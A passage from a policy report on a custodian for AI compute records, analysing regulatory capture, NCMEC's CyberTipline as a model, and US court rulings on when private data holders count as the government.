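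Industry and security agencies sometimes try to influence the same decision, such as whether to release a particular customer's login history. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models several parties, called principals, who each try to influence one agent by promising rewards or penalties. Some principals have legal power to impose terms, as when two levels of government tax the same firm, and these are the closest match for a security agency. The model excludes bribes and campaign contributions.

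The agent in their model cares only about the sum of all the offers. Suppose the release would break the custodian's rules. The provider would withdraw business worth $5 million, and the agency offers a contract worth $7 million, so the custodian gains $2 million by releasing. Now add an overseer who has a 20% chance of detecting the breach and would then impose the $40 million penalty. The expected penalty is $8 million, which turns the $2 million gain into an expected loss of $6 million, so the custodian refuses.

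The two pressures are least likely to balance when the request is secret, which is also when customers most need protection. Bernheim and Whinston assume that every principal observes the outcome, but a provider cannot punish a release it never hears about, so its $5 million no longer affects the custodian's choice. If the chance that the overseer finds out also falls to 1%, the expected penalty is $0.4 million, and the custodian gains $6.6 million by breaking its rules.

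Even a perfect balance between industry and security agencies would not necessarily protect customers. Bernheim and Whinston show that the principals always bring about the final action at the lowest total cost to themselves, and that under some conditions it is also the action they would have chosen together. A customer who can neither reward nor punish the custodian is not a principal, so the principals' choice does not take its losses into account. One argument for a data trust is that legal duties to customers would let them sue, which would give their interests some influence over what the custodian does.

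The custodian might also learn to profit from the contest between industry and security agencies. In Dixit, Grossman and Helpman's *Common Agency and Coordination*, lobbies that compete for government transfers end up in a prisoners' dilemma, and the government takes all the gain. A custodian with vague release rules could be in a position similar to the government's, with each side paying for its favor.

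### How to tell whether a custodian is captured

In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture, proves only that one interested observer expected it.

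They ask three things of anyone who claims that a body is captured. The claimant must give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong, and must show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. The claimant must also prove that the industry intended the shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough.

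If a custodian's records show an unusual number of training runs just below 10^26 operations, the custodian may be accepting low estimates, or developers may be legally keeping their runs small to avoid the duties that apply above that threshold. An overseer could check by using electricity data to recalculate the totals for a random sample of runs. If the recalculated totals were often above the threshold, the overseer would have evidence of a shift toward industry's interests, and could then search correspondence for signs of intent.

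To check for capture by a security agency, the overseer could compare the fields each order authorised with the fields the custodian sent. A custodian that never refuses a request may be captured, or may have received only valid ones. The overseer could test this by occasionally sending a defective request that the custodian should reject. Intent would be much harder to prove because the relevant messages might be classified, so the three-part standard is likely to miss more capture by agencies than by industry. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some cases, because they think false accusations are currently more common. That is reasonable for historians, but a custodian's designer can add safeguards without waiting for proof.

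How much capture is tolerable depends on the alternative. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if scrapping or completely replacing the regulation would be better. A custodian that accepts some doubtful figures may still be worth having, since it can add up the compute used in training runs split between providers. One that secretly passes login histories to an intelligence agency could leave customers worse off than if the records had stayed where they were.

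These tests also require qualified auditors. Another essay in ProMarket lists the shortage of such auditors who can measure capture without bias among the obstacles to preventing it. The shortage could be severe for compute records, because an auditor would have to understand chip telemetry and be allowed to read secret orders, and most people with either qualification have worked for industry or the security agencies.

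## How NCMEC works between platforms and police

American law already places a private nonprofit, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), between technology companies and the police to handle reports of child sexual abuse online. Congress first authorised NCMEC in 1984, and online platforms must send these reports to its CyberTipline. NCMEC is the closest working American model for a clearinghouse of compute records, because Congress made it the only recipient of the reports, decided who else may see them and pays most of its costs. But Congress also requires it to pass on every report, so its history offers little evidence on whether a private custodian would refuse an agency's request.

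### From a platform to a police force

Suppose a photo-storage company checks its customers' uploads against a list of known abuse images and finds a match. Its software compares hashes, as Cankaya's design for data centres does, but such companies often use a looser kind of hash that still matches after someone resizes or compresses a picture.

The U.S. Code's *Reporting Requirements of Providers* requires a platform to report an apparent offence to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible once it has "actual knowledge" of it. The platform does not have to monitor its users or search for illegal material. The statute lists details that would help the police, such as the user's email and IP addresses, the time of the upload and the file itself, but the platform has "sole discretion" over whether to include them. After reporting, it must preserve the contents of the report for a year,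 along with any easily accessible files that might give context.

Most of what outsiders know about the next steps comes from *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory study. NCMEC first works out which police force should have the case. For most countries, and for most reports, its software forwards the report without analysis. A report about an American user goes to a federal agency or to one of 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces, which support local police. If the file belongs to a series that NCMEC already knows, the report often arrives within minutes. Other reports usually take a few days because they wait for an analyst, who may search public websites for clues to the user's location.

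Analysts also label files by the type of content and the estimated age of the children, so that software can recognise the same file next time. They cannot open every file, because courts have treated NCMEC as part of the government under search law. In American cases, NCMEC therefore opens a file only if the platform has marked it as publicly available or as already viewed by the platform's staff. If nobody at the photo company looked at the picture, an officer will probably get a warrant before opening it.

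NCMEC labels a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for the police to act on, and "informational" if it contains too little or if it concerns a viral image that platforms have reported many times. The label helps the police set priorities, but federal agencies can see both kinds. The police have no duty to tell NCMEC the outcome of a case.

### What the statutes provide

Congress first required platforms to report in 1998, directly to law enforcement. A year later, it made the CyberTipline the recipient. The statute names NCMEC and allows a successor to the CyberTipline only if NCMEC operates it, so Congress would have to amend the statute to replace the organisation.

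NCMEC must make each report available to at least one law enforcement agency and, since a 2025 amendment, must include all the supplemental data in it. The permitted recipients are federal, state, local and tribal agencies that investigate crimes against children, and foreign agencies that the Attorney General has designated or that have an established relationship with the FBI, US immigration enforcement or Interpol. NCMEC may otherwise disclose information from a report only to platforms, in a limited form, or in response to legal process. An agency that receives a report must keep it confidential, with exceptions for prosecutors, defendants and court orders, among others.

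NCMEC may give platforms hashes and similar identifiers, but never the images themselves, and platforms may use the identifiers only to stop the exploitation of children. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies by the end of 2025. Its analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding the hash to the list.

Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime, so the people who handle them need legal protection. The U.S. Code bars civil claims and criminal charges against platforms for their reporting work and against NCMEC for running the CyberTipline. The protection does not cover intentional misconduct, malice, some kinds of recklessness, or acts for a purpose unrelated to their duties under these laws.

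The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, strengthened several of these rules.

| Rule | Before May 2024 | Since the REPORT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for a first failure to report | $150,000 | $850,000 for platforms with at least 100 million monthly users; $600,000 for others |
| Maximum fine for a later failure | $300,000 | $1 million for the larger platforms; $850,000 for others |
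| How long platforms must preserve reported material | 90 days | One year, or longer if the platform chooses |
| What platforms must report | Child sexual abuse material | The same, plus child sex trafficking and online enticement |
| NCMEC's outside vendors | No immunity for holding the files | Immunity, with conditions that include encryption and a yearly independent security audit |

The fines apply only to a platform that "knowingly and willfully" fails to report, and the Attorney General enforces them. Nobody is responsible for checking whether a platform reports everything it knows about. Apple sent 267 reports in 2023, while Facebook sent 17.8 million. Grossman and colleagues think such differences may reflect how hard each company looks, so a low number does not prove that a company is breaking the law or that its service is free of abuse.

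### Reports and money

In 2025 NCMEC received 21.3 million reports, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. The reports contained 61.8 million files, including many duplicates. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five accounted for more than 75% of the total. NCMEC identified more than 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. About 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States.

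The yearly number of reports is a poor measure of how much abuse takes place or how well NCMEC performs. It rose from 1.1 million in 2014 to 36.2 million in 2023, then fell to 20.5 million in 2024. The advocacy group Fight the New Drug attributes the fall partly to a new feature that lets platforms bundle reports of viral content, and cites NCMEC's warning that the fall does not mean less harm.

The total also depends on whether platforms are allowed to scan for abuse material. European privacy law stopped them from doing so in December 2020, and reports for EU countries fell by about 58% before a temporary exemption took effect, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The exemption expired in April 2026, so reports may fall again.

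Most of NCMEC's money is federal. The U.S. Code's *Duties and functions of the Administrator* requires a Justice Department office to give NCMEC a grant every year for 16 listed programmes, which include a telephone hotline, help with finding missing children, and one that covers the CyberTipline among other work. According to Grossman and colleagues, government grants and contracts provided about 68% of NCMEC's $58 million in revenue in 2022. NCMEC's 2024 tax filing, as summarised by ProPublica, reported revenue of $64.5 million and expenses of $60.8 million. Federal audit data in ProcurementExpress' *The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children* put its spending of federal money that year at $48.9 million, or about 80% of its expenses. The same audit data would put the 2022 share at about 77% of revenue, so the difference between 68% and 80% probably reflects accounting more than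 growing dependence.

The rest comes from companies and private donors. Meta and the clothing retailer Old Navy were the largest corporate donors in 2022, giving more than $1 million each. Meta also helped pay for the software that NCMEC offers police for managing reports. Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp sent about 85% of all platform reports in 2023, so the company that supplies most of the data also helps fund the custodian. But a gift of $1 million is less than 2% of NCMEC's revenue, and losing it would hurt much less than losing the federal grant. The department that pays the grant also enforces the reporting duty and includes the FBI, so NCMEC would risk most of its income if it tried to withhold something from federal investigators.

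NCMEC's entire 2024 budget, which also paid for its work on missing children, came to less than $3 for each CyberTipline report.

### What the Stanford researchers found

Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including 15 current or former platform employees, eight NCMEC employees and eight people with experience in American law enforcement. About a quarter of the people they approached agreed to talk. They also spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters, where they watched an analyst process reports. When they heard a complaint about a platform or an agency, they asked someone on the other side about it. Nearly all the American officers were specialists in crimes against children, so the study may understate how hard the reports are for an ordinary police department to use. The study is good evidence of how the system works and where people think it fails, but it cannot show how many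 more children the police would reach if NCMEC's reports were better.

The officers had more reports than they could investigate, and choosing which to investigate first was a bigger problem. Two reports might each describe one person uploading one image, and an officer could not tell from them which investigation would lead to a child the uploader was abusing and which would find nothing. Estimates of the share of American reports that lead to an arrest ranged from 5% to 7.6%. Many interviewees thought that full investigation would uncover hands-on abuse in a larger share of cases than that.

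Platforms thought it safer to report too much than too little, and their poor reports made the choice harder. Some companies left important fields blank, or gave the IP address a user had logged in from when the police needed the one used for the upload. Others sent viral images without ticking the box for memes, so an officer might obtain a warrant and then find a picture people had been sharing as a joke or in outrage.

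NCMEC told platforms that were new to reporting which fields matter most, but only in calls. It would not write the advice down, because defence lawyers might then argue that it was directing the companies' searches. A platform could therefore lose the advice when the employee who took the call left. NCMEC preferred that an industry association publish good practice, but many smaller platforms were not members.

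NCMEC's technology improved slowly. Software that could match IP addresses in reports with activity on file-sharing networks was ready in autumn 2020 and would have helped officers identify the more serious offenders. NCMEC had still not connected it to its systems when the researchers asked in late 2023. NCMEC could not use commercial cloud services for the CyberTipline because a cloud company would have had no immunity for storing the files. Its engineers also had to keep the existing system running, and any change had to suit dozens of police agencies with different preferences.

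NCMEC's nonprofit salaries were part of the problem. Its staff described a "never ending cycle" of replacing analysts whom technology companies had hired, and the researchers kept meeting former NCMEC employees on platforms' safety teams. This is the revolving door between a custodian and its industry, but the researchers described a loss of skill and reported no sign that hopes of a platform job had made analysts lenient. The loss could be at least as severe for a compute custodian, whose engineers could earn far more at a cloud company.

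Some interviewees suspected that NCMEC liked high report numbers because they helped it ask for money. One example suggests otherwise, since NCMEC had told a platform that many of its reports concerned a meme that did not count as abuse material. One person at another nonprofit complained that NCMEC's priorities changed with whoever was "cutting them a check", so that it left projects unfinished for years. The complaint may be unfair, but it describes a plausible risk for any custodian that relies on grants for particular projects. Federal money also caused friction. NCMEC received $41.4 million from Congress in the 2023 fiscal year and the 61 Task Forces together received $40.8 million, and some people believed that more money for one would mean less for the other.

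Most officers and platform employees still valued having a single clearinghouse. One former platform employee valued it because, when a foreign government demands data about a user, the platform can direct that government's police to the reports NCMEC already shares through official channels. The platform may then have less need to negotiate alone with an authoritarian state, which is relevant to the risk of capture by foreign agencies.

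### Changes since the study

Congress passed the REPORT Act within weeks of the study's publication. Stanford Internet Observatory's summary of the study, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, had recommended a preservation period of at least 180 days and preferably a year, and the Act provides a year. The Act also gives vendors immunity, which removes the main legal obstacle to using cloud services, although NCMEC still has to do the engineering. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) described several improvements made by July 2024.

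The wider duty to report had a large effect. Between 2024 and 2025, reports of online enticement rose by 158% to 1.4 million, and reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC attributes much of this to the Act. Some of the increase may reflect more crime, but many platforms evidently did not report these crimes when reporting was voluntary. The U.S. Congress also allowed NCMEC to issue guidelines on recognising both crimes, and NCMEC issued them in 2024. They give platforms some written advice of the kind that NCMEC had been reluctant to provide.

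The quality of reports also seems to have improved. In 2022 NCMEC considered only 49% of reports actionable. In 2025 it counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports, which would make referrals about 80% of the total. The comparison is rough because the two 2025 figures add up to more than the 21.3 million reports received, and NCMEC does not explain the difference. Bundling viral images also removes many informational reports from the count without improving the remaining reports.

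More than 10% of company reports in 2025 still lacked the information needed to work out where the offence had occurred. NCMEC publicly named 12 companies that left this information out of more than half their reports, including Zoom, Character Technologies, X.AI and Amazon AI Services. Amazon's AI division sent over 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse material in AI training data, without usable information on offenders or victims. By early 2026 NCMEC had seen significant improvement from Amazon, X.AI and the dating service Grindr. NCMEC cannot make a company fill in a field in a report, so publicity may be its strongest tool.

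The researchers wanted Congress to raise NCMEC's budget so that it could compete for technical staff, but NCMEC spent almost the same amount of federal money in 2024 as in 2023.

### Which features suit compute records

NCMEC receives evidence of crime that is itself illegal to possess. Platforms want the material removed, police want to catch the offenders, and hardly anyone defends the uploader's interest in secrecy. Compute records, by contrast, mostly describe lawful business by paying customers who have trade secrets to protect, and the provider usually wants to keep those customers happy. A compute custodian would therefore start with much less goodwill from the companies that supply its data, and could do more harm by releasing that data.

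The most important difference between NCMEC and a compute custodian is that NCMEC must forward reports to the police. It can decide which agency gets a report and how urgent it looks, but it cannot withhold one. Its rules allow so much disclosure that it would rarely have to break them to please an agency. A compute custodian would have to check each request against its release rules and sometimes refuse, which is unlike anything in NCMEC's routine work.

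NCMEC's software looks for the same email or IP address in different reports, and a compute clearinghouse could still use a similar method to find split training runs. It would need to do better than NCMEC did at the time of the Stanford study, when NCMEC's automatic system found only exact matches and missed usernames that differed by one character. A customer who rents chips through two subsidiaries would easily evade such a system, so the custodian would also have to record who owns each customer.

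Keeping detailed records with the provider also suits compute. A provider could send the custodian a short report with the customer's name and the number of chip-hours, which would oblige the provider to keep the detailed telemetry for a year. The custodian would then hold less data that a thief could steal, and an investigator with proper authority could still obtain the detail. The closed list of recipients and the limits on how they may use the data are also worth copying. For example, a trade regulator that received a customer's name to enforce export rules could be barred from passing it to an intelligence agency.

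It would be a mistake to give compute providers the discretion that platforms have over what a report contains. Providers would often leave out the utilisation figure, which decided the result for the invented record. Fixed fields should be easier to require for compute than for platforms, because compute providers already have the billing data and would not have to search anyone's files. The fines would also have to be much larger. A provider might treat an $850,000 penalty as a cost of doing business, since it is about 1% of the $86 million that the invented customer spent in one quarter.

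A compute custodian could afford to check each report more carefully than NCMEC can, because very large training runs are rare compared with uploads of illegal images. A custodian with a budget of $5 million and 500 reports a year could spend $10,000 on each, enough for an engineer to compare the provider's figures with electricity data. The reports for a medical model and a dangerous one could still be identical, since both models may use the same chips for the same number of days.

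Copying NCMEC's immunity would require more care. Providers would want protection from customers who sue over reports the law required, which seems reasonable. But the custodian doesn't need immunity to hold lawful records, and broad immunity would make it harder for customers to sue over a wrongful release. Congress could protect the custodian when a release follows the rules and leave it liable when one doesn't.

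The exception for legal process is a larger risk. It probably matters little at NCMEC, because the police receive the reports anyway. But at a compute custodian, an agency could subpoena the login history that the release rules had withheld. The statute would have to specify which kinds of order are enough for each level of detail, and give the custodian the right and the money to contest an order in court.

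## Court rulings on when a private data holder counts as the government

The rulings that keep NCMEC's analysts from opening many files could also affect a custodian of compute records. If the custodian had legal powers similar to NCMEC's, courts might treat it as part of the government, even if its founders set it up to be independent.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" but binds only the government and those who act for it. A detective who wants to read a suspect's files usually needs a warrant, which a judge grants only if the files probably contain evidence of a crime. A cloud company that reads the same files on its own initiative may break its contract or a privacy statute, but it does not violate the Fourth Amendment.

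Courts treat a private body as a state actor, meaning its conduct counts as the government's, when the government is sufficiently responsible for what the body did. Without this rule, the police could avoid warrants by asking companies to do their searching.

### Function, compulsion and nexus

Federal appeals courts use overlapping tests to decide when a private party's act counts as the government's. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Guard* (2025) lists three. The function test is whether the private party performs a public function, the compulsion test is whether the government forced it to act, and the nexus test is whether the two cooperated so closely that the act is fairly the government's own. To find a nexus, courts look for coercion, a government role in management, or "significant encouragement"; official approval alone is not enough. A defendant who wants a court to exclude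 evidence has to prove the connection to the government.

A compute custodian could meet any of these tests. If Congress had it investigate export crimes, it would be performing a police function. A law that ordered it to examine customers' code would be compulsion. If an intelligence officer regularly told its staff which customers' telemetry to pull, a court would probably find a nexus.

A private body can count as the government when the government encourages a search without ordering it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches. Federal rules required some of the tests and only permitted others, but the government had removed the legal obstacles to the optional tests and made clear that it wanted the results. The Court upheld the testing as reasonable without a warrant, so a private body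 that counts as the government may still be allowed to search.

Courts sometimes have to decide whether an entire organisation is part of the government. *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) concerned the passenger railway Amtrak, which had refused to display an artist's political billboard. Congress had stated in the law creating Amtrak that it was not a government agency. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was still part of the government for constitutional purposes, because Congress had created it by special law to pursue public goals and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its board. In a 2010 Supreme Court case, both sides accepted that the same was true of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created to inspect auditors.

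*Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001) went further, since no statute had created the association, which ran school sports in Tennessee. But public schools made up 84% of its members, state education officials sat on its boards, and its staff could join the state pension scheme. The Court found the association so entwined with the state that its decisions were the state's. It also admitted that the criteria "lack rigid simplicity", which makes it hard for a custodian's designer to predict whether it would count as the government.

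### Why NCMEC counts as government

The Tenth Circuit was the first appeals court to rule in detail on NCMEC's status, in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). AOL's software had matched the hash of one image attached to a customer's email. AOL forwarded the unopened email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote in the court's opinion that NCMEC was a governmental entity and that, even if it was not, it had acted as the government's agent. The analyst had also gone beyond AOL's search by opening the email and the other three attachments, any of which might have contained private, legal material.

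The Second Circuit reached the same conclusion about NCMEC nine years later, mostly because of its powers and duties. Federal statutes require NCMEC to work with law enforcement in more than a dozen ways, many of which involve powers that no other private body has. Among other examples, the court noted that NCMEC alone receives platforms' reports, must pass them on and has immunity for handling illegal images.

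The court also relied on the history of NCMEC's role in the statute. In 1984 Congress authorised grants for a national clearinghouse that any suitable public agency or nonprofit could have run. In 1999 it named NCMEC in the statute and directed the money to it. The amount of federal money mattered little to the court's reasoning, so a compute custodian funded entirely by fees could still count as governmental. Incorporating privately would do little to prevent that, because the test is "what the entity does, not how it is organized", a line the Second Circuit quotes from *Ackerman*.

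### Why the platforms stayed private

Wesley Guard, the defendant in the Second Circuit case, still lost his appeal, because it was the messaging service Kik that had searched his account. Kik ran Microsoft's PhotoDNA software, which compared users' files with hashes that NCMEC supplied, and an employee reviewed each match before reporting it. Guard argued that using NCMEC's hashes made Kik a government agent.

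The Second Circuit required more than this. It had no evidence that NCMEC had encouraged Kik to use the software, or that NCMEC owned the software or controlled Kik's access to it. The law required Kik to report what it found, but not to search. The court limited its holding to the facts of the case, so a defendant with better evidence of encouragement might win. NCMEC therefore had some reason for its past reluctance to give platforms written advice.

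In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit was more tolerant of contact between companies and the police. Yahoo had investigated accounts involved in the sale of child abuse in the Philippines, reported its findings to NCMEC, and discussed them with federal agents. The court held that neither Yahoo nor Facebook had become a government agent, because both had their own business reasons for keeping such material off their services. It also held that a subpoena for basic account information was not a search, which suggests that the Constitution may not protect customers' level 1 compute records.

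Whether a private data holder counts as the government depends partly on where the case is heard. Lu explains that the Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the private party meant to help the government or serve its own ends. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits use the function, compulsion and nexus tests, while the First Circuit weighs several factors, including how far the government controlled the search. A private motive can be easy to establish. In one Seventh Circuit case, Facebook's bare statement that it had an "independent business purpose" for monitoring was enough.

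Compute providers could say the same about billing data and the cluster readings they use to run their data centres. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would not have turned them into government agents, because it required them to report training runs they knew about but did not order them to look for any. She sees more risk in a rule that made providers inspect training data or model code. There is no public sign that the largest providers do this now, so they would struggle to show they had started for commercial reasons.

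A custodian could create the same problem for providers without any new statute. If it counted as governmental and gave them detection software with instructions to run it on every customer, a court might find the encouragement that was missing from Guard's case. Asking for a fixed set of figures that providers already record would be much safer.

### When officials repeat a private search

The private search doctrine lets the government repeat a private party's search without a warrant, as long as it goes no further. In the leading case, *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package and found bags of white powder. A federal agent could inspect the package without a warrant because there was "virtual certainty" that he would find nothing else of significance. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), private individuals had opened boxes of film and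 read the explicit labels but had not viewed the films, so federal agents needed a warrant to watch them.

Courts disagree about what this means for a file that software has matched by its hash but no employee has opened. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026) lists two circuits that require no warrant for an exact match, the Fifth in *Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth in *Miller* (2020). On the other side it lists the Ninth in *Wilson* (2021), the Second in *Maher* (2024) and the Fourth in *Lowers* (2026). It leaves out the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), decided three weeks earlier, which sided with the Fifth and Sixth and makes the split three to three.

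The courts that require a warrant compare an unopened file to a sealed container. A Google employee may have looked at an identical file, but that file belonged to someone else, and Fourth Amendment rights are personal. These courts also treat the hash as something like the label on a film box, because it does not describe what an officer will see when opening the file.

The Eleventh Circuit rejects the comparison between a hash and a label, since a hash depends on every one and zero in the image. According to a manual the court quotes, the chance that two different files share a hash is about one in nine quintillion. The court thinks a computer comparing hashes is less likely to make a mistake than a person comparing pictures. It answers the point about personal rights by saying that the match shows the same file in the suspect's own account. This reasoning is persuasive about accuracy but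 less so about privacy, since a very reliable prediction of what a locked drawer contains does not normally let the police open it.

The part of the argument about inexact matches is the most useful for compute records. Google's video tool in the *Johnson* case also flagged altered clips and longer videos that contained a known clip. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had applied the private search doctrine to an inexact match, and it declined to do so. A classifier that infers from power draw and network traffic that a customer is training a large AI model is far less exact than Google's tool. A provider's automated alert would therefore give officials very weak authority to open the customer's code without a warrant.

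Lu points out that a provider could strengthen the government's position by having an employee check each alert, because officials could then repeat the employee's search. But the provider would need its own business reason for the check. Otherwise, the employee might count as a government agent, and the search would no longer be private.

The U.S. Supreme Court has had an opportunity to settle the question. In January 2026, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use a video that Snapchat's software had flagged in Michael Gasper's account. According to Courthouse News, the majority reasoned that the government had only reviewed the report it received and had not searched his phone or account. Gasper asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case in April, according to the docket for *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026). Wisconsin waived its right to respond,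 but filed a response on June 1 after the Court requested one. The case had not resolved the split by July 31, when the D.C. Circuit called the answer unclear.

### Which compute records the Constitution protects

Whether a custodian is a state actor matters much less if nobody has a constitutional right to keep the records private. Under the third-party doctrine, people traditionally lost Fourth Amendment protection for information they gave to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. The bank customer lost even though federal law required the bank to keep copies of his cheques, so requiring providers to keep compute records would not by itself give their customers that protection.

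The U.S. Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine for phone location records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a phone's location from the mobile network. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this to two hours of data from Google. The police were looking for a bank robber and had a warrant for the locations of all phones within 150 metres of the bank. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Five justices held that obtaining the data was a search, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but relied on property rights. The Court left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

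Elena Kagan's majority opinion gave two reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine. Location data reveals far more about a person than cheques or dialled numbers do. It is also "not truly shared" in the ordinary sense, because it is collected automatically when people use their phones, and phones are hard to avoid using in modern life. The government argued that users had chosen to turn on Location History, but Kagan replied that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in.

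Compute totals look more like bank records on both counts. How many chips a company rented and when it rented them reveal little about anyone's private life, and the provider needs these figures to send a bill. A company that signs a contract for 20,000 chips has also made a more deliberate choice than someone who taps through a phone's setup screens. Lu, who wrote before *Chatrie*, thinks usage logs and compute purchase records probably have no Fourth Amendment protection. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the bank and telephone cases without overruling them, which supports her view.

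But *Chatrie* also gives customers some arguments. The majority refused to exempt small amounts of data, partly because officials could select any two hours from an "all-encompassing database". A clearinghouse that held years of records from every large provider would be such a database for AI development. Its login histories could show where engineers were and when, which would make them more like location data than like an invoice. The majority also compared Location History to emails and documents that people regard as their own even when Google stores them, and some customers may see detailed logs of their work the same way.

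Courts have only begun to decide how far *Chatrie* extends. In the D.C. Circuit case, Senior Judge Raymond Randolph wrote separately that *Chatrie* did not help a man who had chosen to store illegal videos with Google, and that lower courts must follow the bank case wherever it directly applies. His two colleagues did not decide the point. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, predicted that the decision would "send seismic waves" through Fourth Amendment law, CyberScoop reported. Neither opinion addresses business customers, so the status of compute totals is still unsettled, although the government probably has the better case.

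Telemetry is harder to classify, because providers collect it for their own purposes but it can reveal what a customer is doing. In a 2018 case about smart electricity meters in Naperville, Illinois, the Seventh Circuit held that a city utility conducts a search when it records a home's power use every 15 minutes, because the readings show what goes on inside. The court allowed the programme because the utility was not looking for evidence of crime, but warned that its conclusion might change if the police had easier access to the data. Homes get more protection than data centres, but a custodian that counted as governmental and collected power readings would be in a similar position to the utility and would have a legal reason to limit police access to them.

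Customers have their strongest claim over level 4, the content of the work. Lu argues that a company that encrypts its training data and keeps the key has done the equivalent of locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which has never barred the police from trying to read a document. Lu replies that anyone can learn a language, but nobody can guess a modern encryption key. She also thinks the Supreme Court's later decisions on phones favour her side.

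Providers might try to avoid the problem by having customers consent to inspection in their terms of service. Courts disagree about whether such terms remove protection against the government as well as against the provider. In October 2026, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues asked the Supreme Court to decide this in light of *Chatrie*, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed on behalf of the defendant Adam Blocker. In any case, the current terms of the three largest cloud companies are probably too weak to count as consent. As Lu notes, none of the companies says in its terms that it will monitor content for law enforcement.

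Lu raises a separate objection under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. A duty to report names, dates and chip-hours would probably survive a challenge, because that information is factual and uncontroversial. A duty to say whether a customer's model could be used maliciously is less likely to survive, because it requires an opinion. Lu thinks an order to write software that breaks a customer's encryption would be the most vulnerable, because courts have treated code as a form of speech. Her distinction suggests that a custodian should ask providers for measurements and judge any danger itself.

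Many of the customers that interest the US government could not use these Fourth Amendment arguments. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply when American agents searched the Mexican homes of a Mexican citizen who had no voluntary ties to the United States. The 2024 draft rule targeted foreign customers, some of whom would be in a similar position.

### Review before the records leave

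The company that holds records may have rights in them even if the customer does not. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city ordinance that required hotels to keep guest details for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotel keeper who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because hotels had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they were punished for refusing it.

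The protection is modest, because the city could still require hotels to keep the registers and officers could get them with an administrative subpoena, which they can issue themselves without probable cause. The hotel only needs a chance to challenge the subpoena before it faces a penalty. The Court also recognises an exception for industries with a long history of close regulation, such as firearms dealing and mining. It refused to extend that exception to hotels, and cloud computing has much less of a history of regulation than hotels do.

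*Patel* would help a compute provider or a private custodian object to a sudden demand for customer logs. A custodian that was legally part of the government would have a weaker claim, because the Fourth Amendment protects people from the government and does not settle disputes between two public bodies. Its right to a hearing would have to come from a statute.

### The three designs under the tests

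Much depends on how the law sets up each body, so the entries below assume a typical version.

| Feature that points towards state-actor status | Audit firm | Clearinghouse | Data trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law makes it the only recipient of mandatory reports, as with NCMEC | No, if several firms compete | Likely | Only if the law requires providers to deposit records |
| It must pass what it receives to officials, as with NCMEC | Usually only its opinion | Likely | Unlikely, since trustees control release |
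| It has powers or immunities that other private bodies lack | Possible, such as a right to enter data centres | Likely | Unlikely |
| Government created it and appoints most of its board, as with Amtrak | No | Possible | Possible, if officials name the trustees |
| Officials help to run it, as in *Brentwood* | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely, if officials stay off the board |
| An agency tells it which customers to examine | Possible, if a regulator assigns the work | Possible | Unlikely without the trustees' consent |
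| Overall likelihood | Low, unless a regulator directs the audit | High | Low to moderate |

The clearinghouse scores highest because the features that make it useful also made NCMEC governmental. Without mandatory reports to a single place, it would have trouble finding training runs that customers split between providers. Congress could license two or three competing clearinghouses and let them exchange data. This would weaken the comparison with NCMEC but create more databases to secure.

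A licence would probably not make an audit firm a state actor, because government approval alone does not tie the firm's conduct closely enough to the government. The laboratories that test chips for export are probably still private for the same reason, even though the Bureau of Industry and Security can withdraw their qualification at will. That could change if the Bureau used the threat of withdrawal to tell a laboratory whom to investigate.

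Different parts of an arrangement can also have different legal status. If a data trust hired an audit firm to check the records and a clearinghouse to collect them, a court could find that only the clearinghouse was a state actor. The tests apply to particular conduct as well as to whole organisations, so a private trust could become a government agent for a single search that an agency asked it to carry out.

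### What the status would change

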